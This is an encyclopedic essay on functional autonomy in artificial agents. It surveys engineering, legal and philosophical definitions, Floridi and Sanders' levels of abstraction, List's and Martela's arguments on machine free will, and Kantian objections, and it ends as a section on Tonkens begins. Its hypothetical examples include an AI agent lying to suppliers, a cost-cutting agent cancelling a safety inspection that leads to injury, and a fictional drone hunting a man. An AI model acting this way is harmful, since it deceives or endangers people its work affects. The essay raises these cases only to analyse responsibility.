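# Functional autonomy in artificial agents: what it means and why some ethicists find it unsatisfactory

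## What functional autonomy means

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. It has functional autonomy to the extent that it can perform tasks, choose among actions and adapt to new situations without continuous human direction. "Choose" here means only that the agent had several possible actions and took one. Because functional autonomy depends only on what an agent does, a delivery robot that finds its way round a blocked pavement has some of it, whether or not the robot understands what a pavement is.

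The concept has become important in ethics because people now give machines work that used to need a person's judgement, such as driving, trading or selecting military targets. They also now give much office work to AI agents. These agents run on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it), and they plan and use tools such as browsers, code and files.

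Some philosophers think functional autonomy is all the autonomy that agency requires. Others object that it is not self-government, that it leaves nobody responsible when a machine does harm, or that it takes control away from people. Still others defend it within limits. The phrase has no single agreed definition, and engineers, philosophers of action and writers on the ethics of language models each use it differently.

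### Three uses of the phrase

Engineers call a system autonomous when it works properly without direct human intervention. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, gives this as the ordinary sense in AI research: the machine gathers information through its sensors and acts on it without human input in between. The United States Department of Defense used the word the same way in a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which, once active, select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Wheeler, *Autonomy*).

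Legislators have borrowed the engineers' sense. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission, treats a robot's autonomy as a purely technological ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world without outside control. *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics* (Funk and Coeckelbergh, 2020) reproduces a draft definition from 2016, in which a smart robot acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment. The robot must adapt its behaviour to that environment but need not be able to learn. The narrow wording was useful because the 2017 resolution also suggested a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, and members could call a robot autonomous without crediting it with a will.

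Philosophers of action ask what distinguishes an agent from an object that is merely acted on, and they usually answer that an agent acts on intentions. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 philosophical papers on AI agents and found that this is where philosophers and software engineers differ most clearly. Engineers use "agent" as a technical term for software that acts on its own, while philosophers tie agency to intentionality and mental states.

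Writers in a minority philosophical tradition loosen that tie and look for criteria in behaviour. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as the marks of an agent. Daniel Dennett, as Spiegel recounts, described computers as "intentional systems", meaning that people may ascribe purposes to them. These writers use functional autonomy to help answer whether a machine's conduct is enough to make it an agent, whereas engineers who call a vacuum cleaner autonomous usually take no view on that question.

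The most demanding use comes from machine ethics. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes ten criteria for judging language models used where moral questions arise, and functional autonomy is one of them. He defines it as the practical ability to carry out complex tasks with moral consequences, while keeping to ethical objectives, "without constant human oversight". The system must adapt to novel situations and stay within ethical guardrails. His running example is a hypothetical driverless public bus. Brophy denies that this amounts to free will, genuine understanding or autonomy in Kant's sense. He would measure functional autonomy by how well a system completes complex tasks and resolves problems without frequent human adjustment, though he concedes that the tools for measuring this are still immature.

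Brophy's definition requires an agent to keep to ethical objectives. An engineer would count an AI agent as autonomous, perhaps highly so, if it ran for a month with no help while lying to its owner's suppliers, but Brophy would not. A reader who sees a system called "functionally autonomous" therefore has to ask whether the writer is only reporting an ability or also vouching for good behaviour. Most of the dispute among ethicists concerns the ability alone, which can serve bad purposes as well as good ones.

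### Independence, means and ends

"Without human direction" can also mean several things. A system may run unattended for a long time (independence from people), choose how to do its job (choice of means), or choose what its job is (choice of ends). A system can have a lot of one kind and almost none of another.

A household thermostat can run all winter without anyone touching it, so it is very independent. But it doesn't choose how to reach the temperature the householder sets. It always turns the boiler on below that temperature and off above it. It therefore meets the engineers' minimal test for autonomy but lacks functional autonomy, because it neither chooses its means nor adapts. A thermostat that learns when the family gets up and starts the heating earlier on weekdays has a little functional autonomy.

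A self-driving car has much more functional autonomy. The passenger names a destination, and the car chooses the lane, the speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and when to brake. Wheeler argues that a car that had to consult a person before classifying an object or acting would not be autonomous in any reasonable sense, and would defeat the purpose of building one. But people still decide how much freedom the car has in choosing how to reach the destination, sometimes in ways that someone watching it drive couldn't see.

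Wheeler's example is an Uber test car that struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. The software had selected the right action but could not carry it out, because Uber's engineers had left the car without automatic emergency braking, fearing that false alarms would make the car behave erratically.

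Suppose a firm's finance director tells an AI agent to cut travel costs by a tenth this quarter and gives it access to the booking system, expense records and company email. Overnight, the agent reads two years of receipts and finds that late bookings account for much of the overspending. It moves thirty trips to cheaper fares, emails a hotel chain to ask for a lower rate, and drafts a rule requiring staff to book two weeks ahead. When an airline announces a strike, it rebooks the affected passengers by train. No person chose these steps. The car can only steer, accelerate and brake, whereas the agent can do most of what a clerk with a computer can do.

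The director chose the end, but she did not say how many hours of an employee's time are worth fifty pounds of savings, or whether the firm should still send someone to visit a customer who is thinking of leaving. The agent has to settle such matters to finish the job, if only by ignoring them. Whether to call this choosing means or choosing small ends of its own is partly a matter of taste. In practice, the vaguer the instruction, the more of the firm's priorities the agent sets.

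Funk and Coeckelbergh sort tools into six forms according to what the human body supplies and what the tool takes over. The user of a hand axe provides the energy, movement and control, while a weaving machine takes over the energy and routine movement. In embedded technical autonomy, the machine also solves some problems by itself, within aims people have set. In technical semi-autonomy, it sets some aims of its own while people monitor it. Their example is a social robot that starts memory games with its owner to train his attention because he keeps forgetting his door key. The travel agent resembles this robot. They wrote that a tool with complete autonomy is science fiction, though not inconceivable, and that "tool" might then be the wrong word for it.

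The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose analysis Wheeler adopts and extends, looked beyond an agent's conduct to what produces it. She asked how far the agent's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within the system rather than from an outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. All of these come in degrees, so for Boden autonomy does too. A purely functional test would not distinguish between two machines that behave identically, but Boden's measure could if one had learned the behaviour and a programmer had written it into the other.

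Wheeler thinks that even Boden's conditions are not enough for full autonomy, which also requires an agent to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. The travel agent has no such plan and will not drop the firm's flights for another project that has come to matter more to it.

### Running unaided and having the last word

Gounaris and Kosteletos (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Algorithm of Good*, distinguish technical autonomy, the ability to operate unaided, from decisional autonomy, the authority to make the final decision. In a passage quoted by Cheong and colleagues, they observe that a system may be "technically autonomous while remaining merely advisory in decisional terms". The finance director could have set up her agent this way. It would read the same receipts and find the same savings overnight, but in the morning she would find a list of proposed changes instead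 of new bookings. The agent would have the same technical autonomy but no power to act on its results.

A system can also have final control over a decision but very few options. A thermostat, for example, controls whether the boiler runs, but it can do little more than switch it on or off.

Gounaris and Kosteletos, writing about moral and legal judgement, distinguish advisory systems from "regulatory" ones, which people entrust with the final decision. They warn that an advisory system may tacitly become regulatory when the people it advises assume that AI is objective and effective. The same could easily happen in the finance office. If the list has three hundred lines and the director approves them all with one click, the agent has in effect made the bookings, even though she formally keeps the authority. Classifying a system by its decisional autonomy therefore requires knowing how people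 use it as well as how its designers meant them to.

Evidence on how much work AI agents can do unaided comes mainly from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates an agent's "time horizon", the length of task at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours, before a correction in March lowered recent estimates by up to a fifth. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which are all in software.

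### Personal and moral autonomy

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by values and aims that are one's own and that one can examine and revise. Doctors are concerned with it when they ask a patient for consent, as are courts when they ask whether an old man signed his will freely. Philosophers commonly attach two conditions to it. The competence condition is that the person can understand her situation, reason about it and act on her conclusions. The authenticity condition is that her values are really her own, and not the result of manipulation or of pressures she would reject if she saw them clearly. A woman whose sect has taught her since childhood to distrust hospitals may reason faultlessly from that distrust. She then meets the competence condition but may not meet the authenticity condition.

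Personal autonomy does not require much functional autonomy. A patient with paralysis may depend on a carer for every movement and still decide fully for himself how he wants to live. The travel agent can do a great deal in a night, so it has considerable functional autonomy, but it has little personal autonomy because saving money is the finance director's aim, which the agent pursues because she typed it in.

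Kant's notion of autonomy was stricter. According to Andrews Reath's *Autonomy, ethical* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Kant held that rational agents can lay down universally valid moral principles through their own will, and that only principles that originate in their own reason bind them. The opposite is heteronomy, government by ends or rules from outside oneself. Kant counted convention, the will of God and even a person's own desires as external to reason, and none of these gives her a reason to act unless she takes it as one. An autonomous agent must therefore be able to examine critically any reason she is offered, and to act on reasons that do not depend on what she currently wants or values.

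This is why personal and moral autonomy can diverge even in human beings. A burglar who has thought hard about his life and is content with it may well satisfy the competence and authenticity conditions, but Kant would not call his burglaries autonomous, because the desire for money governs them. Kant also made the capacity for moral autonomy the basis of human dignity and of duties not to coerce or deceive others. If a being has moral autonomy, then, others have duties toward it, and no such duties follow from a car's ability to change lanes.

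Funk and Coeckelbergh distinguish a descriptive use of "autonomy", for what a technical system does, from a normative use that belongs to human life and society. They worry that people who describe robots in human terms will move from the descriptive use to the normative one and attach human values to machines without noticing. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, likewise sees only a surface similarity between autonomy as a condition of moral agency and autonomy as a description of a system's operational capacities.

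Spiegel is less sure that the line is firm. She reports that philosophers such as Julian Nida-Rümelin complain that engineers confuse autonomy with automatism. The Greek *nomos* in "autonomy" means law, and the second half of "automaton" has to do with movement, so an autonomous being sets its own rules, while an automaton makes the movements that someone has programmed. Spiegel replies that learning algorithms operate more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does, and she concludes that the boundary is fluid. She is right about functional autonomy, which plainly comes in degrees. Her reply is a weaker objection to Kant's idea, because even if a machine did more and more by itself, that wouldn't show where its principles get their authority.

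### Who answers for what a machine does

The debate also depends on several words for answering for harm, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. Suppose the travel agent cancels an engineer's visit to inspect a customer's crane because the flight was the most expensive on the list, and the crane later fails and injures a worker.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty. The firm may owe the worker or customer money, under some legal rules even if none of its employees was careless. Accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome and answer to others for it. The finance director may have to tell the board why an agent with access to the booking system could cancel a safety inspection, whatever a court later decides about compensation.

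Moral responsibility concerns whether praise or blame would be fitting. For the director, that depends on what she knew and could have foreseen. If a colleague had warned her that the agent treated all trips alike, most people would blame her. If she had excluded inspections from its task but a software fault had overridden her, they probably would not, though she would still have to account for the episode and the firm might still have to pay.

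A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and who, on most accounts, can deserve blame for them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Moral Agent* takes a similar definition from the philosopher James Moor and also defines a moral patient, a being to whom others have moral obligations. Battaglia adds a social requirement that responsible people can respond to blame with justification or remorse and can recognise others who ask them for reasons as their moral equals, which she thinks no machine can do. Brophy assumes that the systems he evaluates are not moral agents, and suggests that culpability probably lies with some combination of designers, companies and regulators.

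Something can act without being a moral agent. A toddler can push another off a step on purpose, but sensible adults do not hold her morally responsible for the resulting broken wrist. Spiegel similarly thinks people could regard artificial agents as intentional agents, like infants and complex animals, without attributing moral responsibility to them.

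## The view that functional autonomy is enough for agency

Philosophers who judge agency by function would count a machine with enough functional autonomy as an agent and treat what it understands or feels as a separate question. They think people should judge machines the way they judge dogs. Without examining a dog's inner life, people agree that it fetched a ball. They see it run to where the ball fell and swerve when the ball bounces, and they conclude that it acted.

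The best argument for this view is that human beings are also made of mindless parts. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's description of a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out agency, people would not be agents either. Dennett thought biology had found no extra ingredient in people that could explain their agency. The argument concludes that agency depends on how the parts work together, which is a matter of function.

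The example of firms also supports the argument. Economists explain a company's behaviour by treating it as an agent that seeks profit, even though it has no brain of its own. List regards organised groups and AI systems as two examples of a similar phenomenon.

If the argument succeeds, a machine's materials do not disqualify it from agency. But the argument does not establish which kinds of functioning are enough, and functionalists disagree about this.

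### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are the features someone has chosen to record. For example, the buyer of a second-hand car might record its price, age and mileage, while a mechanic records the wear on the brake pads and the pressure in each cylinder.

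At a given level, the system's state *x* is the set of values its observables have at one moment. A transition rule *R* takes the current state and an outside stimulus *i* and gives the next state, *R*(*x*, *i*). A system is interactive if a stimulus can change *x*, autonomous if *x* can also change without a stimulus, and adaptable if *R* itself can change. Something that meets all three criteria at a level is an agent at that level.

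The finance director's travel agent seems to qualify. It is interactive because news of the strike changes its plans. It is autonomous because it moves from reading receipts to changing bookings without any new message. It is adaptable if it starts to rank a budget airline lower after the airline cancels three flights in a month, because its rule for choosing flights has then changed.

Adaptability is the hardest of the three criteria to apply. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, illustrates them with a self-driving car that learns of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver. The car is clearly interactive, but it may only be applying its usual route-finding rule to a new map. The example would illustrate adaptability better if repeated delays on one road changed how the car planned later journeys.

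Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold on the observables. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. They think this is most informative for software, where the observables are numbers. The director might decide, for example, that the number of cancelled safety inspections must stay at zero. This standard is severe, because one booking error that cancelled a crane inspection would make the travel agent evil, even in a year of otherwise careful bookings.

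### A machine that learns noughts and crosses

Floridi and Sanders use a machine that learns noughts and crosses to show that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction. The computer scientist Donald Michie described such a machine in 1961. It had about three hundred matchboxes, one for each position it might face, each holding coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the right box. After a win, the operator added beads of the colours the machine had played, and after a loss removed some, so good moves became more likely. Suppose a program now draws and counts the beads.

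Someone who watches a single game can observe the board and whose turn it is. The program is interactive because it responds to the opponent's moves. It is also autonomous if one counts the random draw, since the opponent's move does not determine the result. But the numbers of beads change only after a game ends, so the rule for choosing moves stays the same during the game. At this level the program is not adaptable, and therefore not an agent.

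Someone who watches a tournament of two hundred games sees the program lose often at first, stop making the moves that lost, and eventually become hard to beat. Its rule for choosing moves has changed with experience, so at this level it is an agent.

A programmer who can read the code sees the number of beads in every box. At her level those numbers are part of the state *x*, and the instruction to add beads after a win and remove them after a loss is the fixed rule *R*. The spectator called this learning, but to the programmer it is a change of state under *R*, so at her level the program is not an agent.

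None of these observers is mistaken. They disagree because the bead counts are part of the rule at the tournament level and part of the state at the programmer's level.

### Accountable without being responsible

Philosophers have traditionally distinguished moral evil, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders describe harms from autonomous software as a hybrid of the two. When the travel agent cancels the crane inspection, no person has decided to cancel it, but people did build the agent and give it access to the bookings.

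Floridi and Sanders therefore separate the source of a harm from the person who deserves blame for it. In a passage quoted by Stahl, they call autonomous agents "legitimate sources of im/moral actions". Such a machine is accountable in their sense, which is weaker than having a duty to explain oneself to a board. They do not hold the machine responsible, because a moral agent in their sense need not have the free will or mental states that people usually require before blaming anyone. They say the same of animals. A dog that digs a child out of the snow has done something good, though nobody thinks it considered its duties first.

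People would then censure a machine by correcting its code, disconnecting it from other systems or deleting it, without trying to make it feel guilty.

Engineers do much the same to faulty brakes, however, and nobody calls brakes moral agents. Brey (2014) proposes that artefacts are moral factors instead, meaning parts of an arrangement that have moral implications. A speed bump outside a school is a moral factor because it protects children, but it is not an agent of any kind. Brey's vocabulary can express most of what Floridi and Sanders want to say about the travel agent's effects. Their vocabulary also provides a way to evaluate the agent's own conduct before anyone has found a guilty person. Floridi and Sanders admit that their approach makes the class of moral agents much larger.

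### From the intentional stance to free will

Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting something's behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and will act on them. A chess player takes this stance when she expects her opponent to protect his queen. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system.

List uses this method to argue that an AI system could have free will. He sets three conditions, which he considers individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The system must be an intentional agent, acting toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it could take different courses of action. And it must have causal control, meaning that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. He argues that judges already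 look for these capacities when they hold a competent adult to a contract but excuse someone who did harm while sleepwalking.

List thinks the condition about alternatives follows from explaining a system as an agent. When we explain why someone voted for one party, we assume that she could have voted for another, that she compared them in light of her aims, and that she chose on that basis. We make the same assumptions about the travel agent when we explain why it booked trains when it could have postponed the meetings. If that is the best explanation of the booking, List thinks we have good reason to say that the agent had a choice.

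Dennett sometimes held that a person can act freely without being able to do otherwise. His example was Martin Luther, who said "Here I stand; I can do no other." List thinks Luther did have a choice, because he could have recanted but was not prepared to abandon his values.

For causal control, List asks what would have happened if the intention had been different. Raising an arm in a committee is an action because the person would not have raised it without intending to vote yes, and would have raised it with that intention in similar circumstances. The travel agent's goal seems to pass the same test. Had the director asked it to make journeys as restful as possible, it would have bought different tickets. With the goal of saving money, it would have looked for cheap fares to Lyon just as it did to Leeds. (Whether a goal that the director typed in can be the agent's own is a further question.)

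Determinism seems to threaten this account. If a program is deterministic, the exact state of its circuits at midnight fixes what it does a minute later. List replies that the alternatives free will requires, for people as well as machines, belong to a coarser level of description, the one we would use to explain the agent's conduct. At that level, the agent has information about the strike and its goal is to get staff to their meetings cheaply. Many different circuit states fit this description. Some may lead to train bookings and others to postponed meetings, so the description leaves both outcomes open even though each circuit state has only one successor.

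This kind of openness is common. The description "in the air" fits many exact states of a tossed coin and leaves both heads and tails open, but nobody concludes that the coin chooses. List's argument therefore depends on his further claim that some systems are best explained as agents that choose.

List would credit a system with free will only if treating it as a choosing agent is clearly the better explanation, which excludes simple machines. One can describe a basic chess computer as an agent that wants to win, but also equally well as a function that assigns a next position to every position on the board. One can say a thermostat believes that the room is cold, but the mechanical description is simpler and leaves nothing out. List is therefore stricter than someone who accepts any successful use of the intentional stance as sufficient.

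Many AI systems act only when prompted, so the philosopher Sven Nyholm sees their agency as a collaboration that people initiate, supervise and manage. In reply, List argues that a system can have free will while it is active and be dormant between those periods, like a hibernating animal. This is plausible for the travel agent, which takes hundreds of steps after one instruction, but less so for a chatbot that gives a one-line answer and stops.

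### Voyager and an imagined drone

List offers a framework and does not claim that any current system has free will, but the Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela goes further. In a 2025 study, reported in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he applied the three conditions to Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and to "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He concluded that both seem to meet all three.

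Voyager uses a language model to play Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape, gather materials and make tools from them. It sets itself tasks, breaks them into plans and revises its tactics after seeing what happens in the game. Suppose it has a stone pickaxe and its current task is to make an iron one. It looks for iron ore, which is goal-directed behaviour. It has alternatives, since it could search a nearby cave or dig where it stands, and it compares the two before acting. If its task had been to find food, it would have walked to a field of sheep instead, so the task affects what it does. Someone who knew only that Voyager was trying to make an iron pickaxe could predict much of what it would do over the next ten minutes.

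The drone case works the same way. Suppose its operators order it to kill a particular man, and he leaves his house by the back door. The drone could follow his car, wait at his office or return to base, and it selects the option most likely to complete the order. An observer who described only the motors and the camera would have trouble explaining why the drone went to the office before the man did.

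Martela says in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* that anything meeting all three conditions must have free will. He calls this functional free will, as distinct from physical free will. List dislikes the distinction because it suggests that functional free will is a lesser kind. He holds that free will is a property of agents, not of physics.

Spitenik is fictional, so it shows only what would follow if a drone worked as Martela describes. Voyager exists, but its behavior could also be explained without goals. Its plans are text, and a programmer could say that the model received the words "make an iron pickaxe" and produced the kind of code that usually follows them. Martela's best answer is that the programmer could not predict that code without working out how to get iron in Minecraft, and so would be reasoning about the goal after all.

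### Whether the level decides the answer

The example of the noughts and crosses machine raises an obvious objection to Floridi and Sanders. If whether the machine counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, then whoever chooses the level also decides whether it is an agent.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* develops the complaint by contrasting the user's view of a machine with the designer's. A machine may look like an agent to its user even though a fixed table of instructions controls it. The designer can see the table and knows that the machine cannot modify it. The paper concludes that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

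The choice of level can also affect the moral verdict. Suppose the director's level includes fares and hotel nights but not the purpose of each trip. The cancelled crane inspection then appears only as a saving and violates no threshold, so the travel agent counts as morally good. If the level also included the purpose of each trip, the agent would count as evil.

Floridi and Sanders can reply that a judgment of agency can be relative without being arbitrary. Once the observables are fixed, whether the system meets the criteria is a matter of fact, and the purpose of an inquiry makes some observables more suitable than others. A player preparing for tomorrow's match needs the tournament level because she wants to know whether the machine will repeat yesterday's mistake, while a programmer repairing it needs the code. Floridi and Sanders address the charge of relativism in *Levellism and the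 Method of Abstraction* (2004), and Floridi values the method for making the level of a discussion explicit. Two people arguing about whether a machine is an agent may find that they have been recording different observables.

This is a good reply when people share a purpose, but after an accident they seldom do. The firm that sold the travel agent would prefer to describe it at a level where the agent learned and decided for itself, while the injured worker's lawyer would prefer the level that shows who wrote the instructions. The method makes their disagreement clearer but does not settle which level is right for assigning blame.

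If following a fixed rule at a lower level disqualified the learning program as an agent, it would seem to disqualify people too, because a sufficiently detailed description of a human brain would also show it changing state under fixed physical laws. Critics who prefer the designer's level can answer that nobody designed a person's brain to carry out a particular set of instructions. That difference is reasonable to insist on when discussing responsibility, but it concerns where the rules came from and has little bearing on whether the system acts.

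Figà-Talamanca worries instead that the criteria count too many things as agents. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, the nerves in the tentacle determine where the tentacle bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. He argues that a tentacle is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, yet its movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. He thinks the behaviour of AI systems likewise makes sense only in relation to the people who use them or the wider system around them.

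One could accept that the tentacle is an agent at its own level, but then the word "agent" would no longer distinguish much of interest. The comparison with AI is less secure, because a human travel clerk's bookings also make sense only in relation to the firm's business, and the clerk is certainly an agent. To argue from the octopus that an AI travel agent lacks agency, Figà-Talamanca needs some further difference between the AI and the clerk, such as the clerk's having purposes and a life outside the office.

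### Whether a useful explanation is a true one

Dennett defines an agent as anything that it is useful enough to treat as one, which makes agency depend heavily on the interpreter. List finds this unsatisfactory. For him, successfully explaining something's behaviour by treating it as an agent is evidence that it is one, but doesn't make it one. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because it explains how things fall, but the explanation isn't what makes gravity real.

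Usefulness alone is weak evidence that a description is true, because false descriptions can be useful too. Navigators have long found their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns round the Earth, though no such sphere exists. The evidence is better when nobody can explain the facts without the description. List began with roughly this test, asking in the abstract of his 2024 draft whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as a choosing agent. In the final version he asks for "good explanatory reasons", an easier test to meet, although he still thinks the evidence is strongest where the agential explanation is necessary.

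Indispensability is also a problematic test because it depends partly on who is explaining. List suggests that a system might be too complex to explain in practice without referring to intentions. But if nobody could follow a chess program's workings until a research team found a simple way to do so, it would be odd to say that the program lost its free will when the team published. List can reply that the program never had free will and only the evidence changed, but then its complexity was a poor guide to whether it had free will.

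Evidence about the system's internal states would settle the matter. List himself cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2023 found units inside language models that reliably encoded positions in space and time. Such states could function as beliefs if they guided the model's behaviour. *Interrogating artificial agency* concludes that judging whether a system is an agent requires evidence about its architecture as well as its behaviour. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency.

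Functionalists about the mind care what a system's inner states do, including how they affect one another, but a test of functional autonomy does not measure them. Two artificial travel agents might make identical bookings, one by consulting a model of the firm's travel and the other by looking up answers prepared in advance for every case. They would have the same functional autonomy in making those bookings, but only the first would have anything resembling beliefs. On List's version of the view, then, functional autonomy is good evidence of agency but is not the same thing.

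### Free will in language models

A language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, and the program then draws one, a step known as sampling. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the model does nothing more than this, and he describes the process as a mapping from inputs to outputs learned from data. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to commit itself and regard its actions as its own, and must have thoughts that are about things in their own right. In his view, a language model's apparent thoughts have only derived meaning, like a road sign, which means something because drivers and officials give it a meaning.

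List's account of levels partly answers this objection. A complete description of how a model samples its output does not show that the model never chooses anything, just as a complete description of a person's neurons would not show that she never does. Training a model to predict text may also give it states that work like beliefs. List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who point out that representing the world accurately is useful for many kinds of prediction. They regard whether models have such states as largely an empirical question.

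Derived meaning is a harder problem. No engineer assigned a place to each of the units that Gurnee and Tegmark found, so those units are not much like road signs, whose meanings people assign. But the model learned its geography from text that people wrote. Whether meaning acquired this way is the model's own depends on a theory of meaning, and the model's behaviour and its usefulness to its owners don't provide one.

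Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, is more hopeful and develops a functional definition of free will from Dennett's work. She emphasises whether a system responds to reasons and how well its values align with people's. Responsiveness to reasons could be tested by having the director explain to the travel agent why crane inspections matter. A system that responded to reasons would then stop cancelling them, and would also keep the lift inspections without being told to.

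Functional accounts of this kind lend themselves to measurement. In *A Pragmatic and Empirical Approach to Free Will*, Lavazza (2017) proposed defining free will by five operating conditions and quantifying it. He was contributing to the dispute between Dennett and the writer Sam Harris, who considers free will an illusion. List also accepts that free will may come in degrees. Measurement could show that one language model responds to reasons more reliably than another, but it would not resolve Keshet's doubt that the measured capacities amount to free will.

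In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari object that List confuses functional autonomy with the free will that responsibility requires. The charge is partly unfair, since List says that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. Responsibility also requires moral cognition, which he thinks other animals largely lack. Still, he borrows Dennett's phrase about the free will "worth wanting", and Dennett thought it worth wanting because it supports responsibility. List's version gives responsibility much less support, since an AI agent could meet all three of his conditions and be no more to blame for cancelling an inspection than a chimpanzee would be.

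## The objection that functional autonomy is not self-government

The travel agent could meet all of List's conditions for free will and still spend the night pursuing an aim that the finance director typed in. Many ethicists think this is why it is not autonomous. Their argument has four steps:

1. A being is autonomous only if the ends that govern its conduct are its own.
2. A machine's ends come from its design, its training and the instructions people give it.
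3. Ends that come from those sources are not the machine's own.
4. A machine is therefore heteronomous, however long it runs without help and however well it chooses its means.

People who make this argument often leave out step 3, perhaps because it seems obvious, but critics find it the easiest step to attack.

Critics who raise this objection accept that machines have functional autonomy but deny that it brings the dignity, rights or blame that people associate with self-government. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, took this position in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018). The group held that only human beings have autonomy in the ethical sense, which it defined as the capacity to set one's own standards and choose one's own goals. It therefore considered "autonomous" a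 misnomer for even the most advanced machine, and worried that using the word loosely would weaken an important part of human dignity. The choice of word could also have had legal consequences, because the European Parliament had raised the idea of "electronic persons" only a year earlier.

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, would drop the word "autonomous" even from engineering. He borrows an argument from Richard Alterman, who pointed out that engineers prepare a system, run it, find a fault and then prepare it further. The system's competence is therefore the joint work of people and machine, and Tollon concludes that "autonomous" misdescribes how anyone designs it. His conclusion holds for design, but a self-driving car still drives itself between repairs.

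### Rules that someone else laid down

Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which bind a person only if she wants something, from categorical imperatives, which bind her whatever she wants. "Leave early if you want to avoid the traffic" is hypothetical, so someone who doesn't mind traffic can ignore it. The command not to deceive people is categorical. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI systems follow only hypothetical imperatives. Programmers choose a machine's rules because they expect the results to please its users, so something outside the machine, the users' happiness, governs what it does.

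Manna and Nath think that a machine's good deeds are always like those of Kant's shopkeeper, who charges a child the same price as everyone else because a reputation for fairness is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, and Kant thought his fairness had no moral worth.

The philosopher Thomas Powers suggested that machines might make good Kantians. Kant's ethics consists largely of rules, which computers handle well, and a machine has no weakness of will, so it would do whatever it had worked out it ought to do. Manna and Nath see the lack of weakness of will as a reason why the machine would not be a Kantian agent at all. Kant held that "ought" makes sense only for beings who can act against their reason and choose not to, and does not apply to a perfectly good will, which necessarily follows the moral law.

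Their claim about users' happiness is doubtful. A developer can train the travel agent to refuse if the director asks it to invent receipts, even though the refusal will displease her. But the rule against inventing receipts also came from someone other than the agent, so the Kantian argument does not depend on the claim.

The objection needs an account of when a rule becomes an agent's own. For Kant, this could not depend on who thought of the rule first, because he counted even a person's own desires as outside influences. A woman who learned honesty from her mother can be autonomous in keeping to it if her own reason now requires it. On this reading, a machine is heteronomous if it has no reason of its own with which to accept or reject its rules, not merely because a programmer supplied them.

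Fossa (2020), in *Etica funzionale. Considerazioni filosofiche sulla teoria dell'agire morale artificiale*, makes a similar distinction between carrying out values and determining them. People do both at once, since trying to live by what matters to them also makes them ask what does matter. Machines only carry out values, and Fossa thinks this remains true when a machine learns its values from data. Suppose engineers train a program to advise a bank on mortgages, and it starts rejecting applicants because of their skin colour. The engineers would look for the fault in the data rather than conclude that discrimination is acceptable, because people had already settled which values the program should serve.

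Fossa therefore rejects a well-known chart by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, which plots machines and people on the same two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to values. Wallach and Allen call the middle of the chart "functional morality" and put full moral agents, such as adult humans, at the top. The chart suggests that a machine could become a full moral agent by getting better at what it already does. Fossa replies that getting better at carrying out values never amounts to determining them.

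He also thinks that a person can never be wholly heteronomous. A soldier who burns a village and says he was only following orders did decide to follow them, which is why people still blame him. Calling a machine heteronomous only describes it, but calling a person heteronomous is a criticism, because the person has pretended to give up a freedom he was using all along.

### Tonkens's dilemma

In 2009, Ryan Tonkens posed a dilemma for anyone who wants to build a machine that is a moral agent by Kant's standards. White describes the dilemma and tries to answer it in *Autonomous Reboot*.

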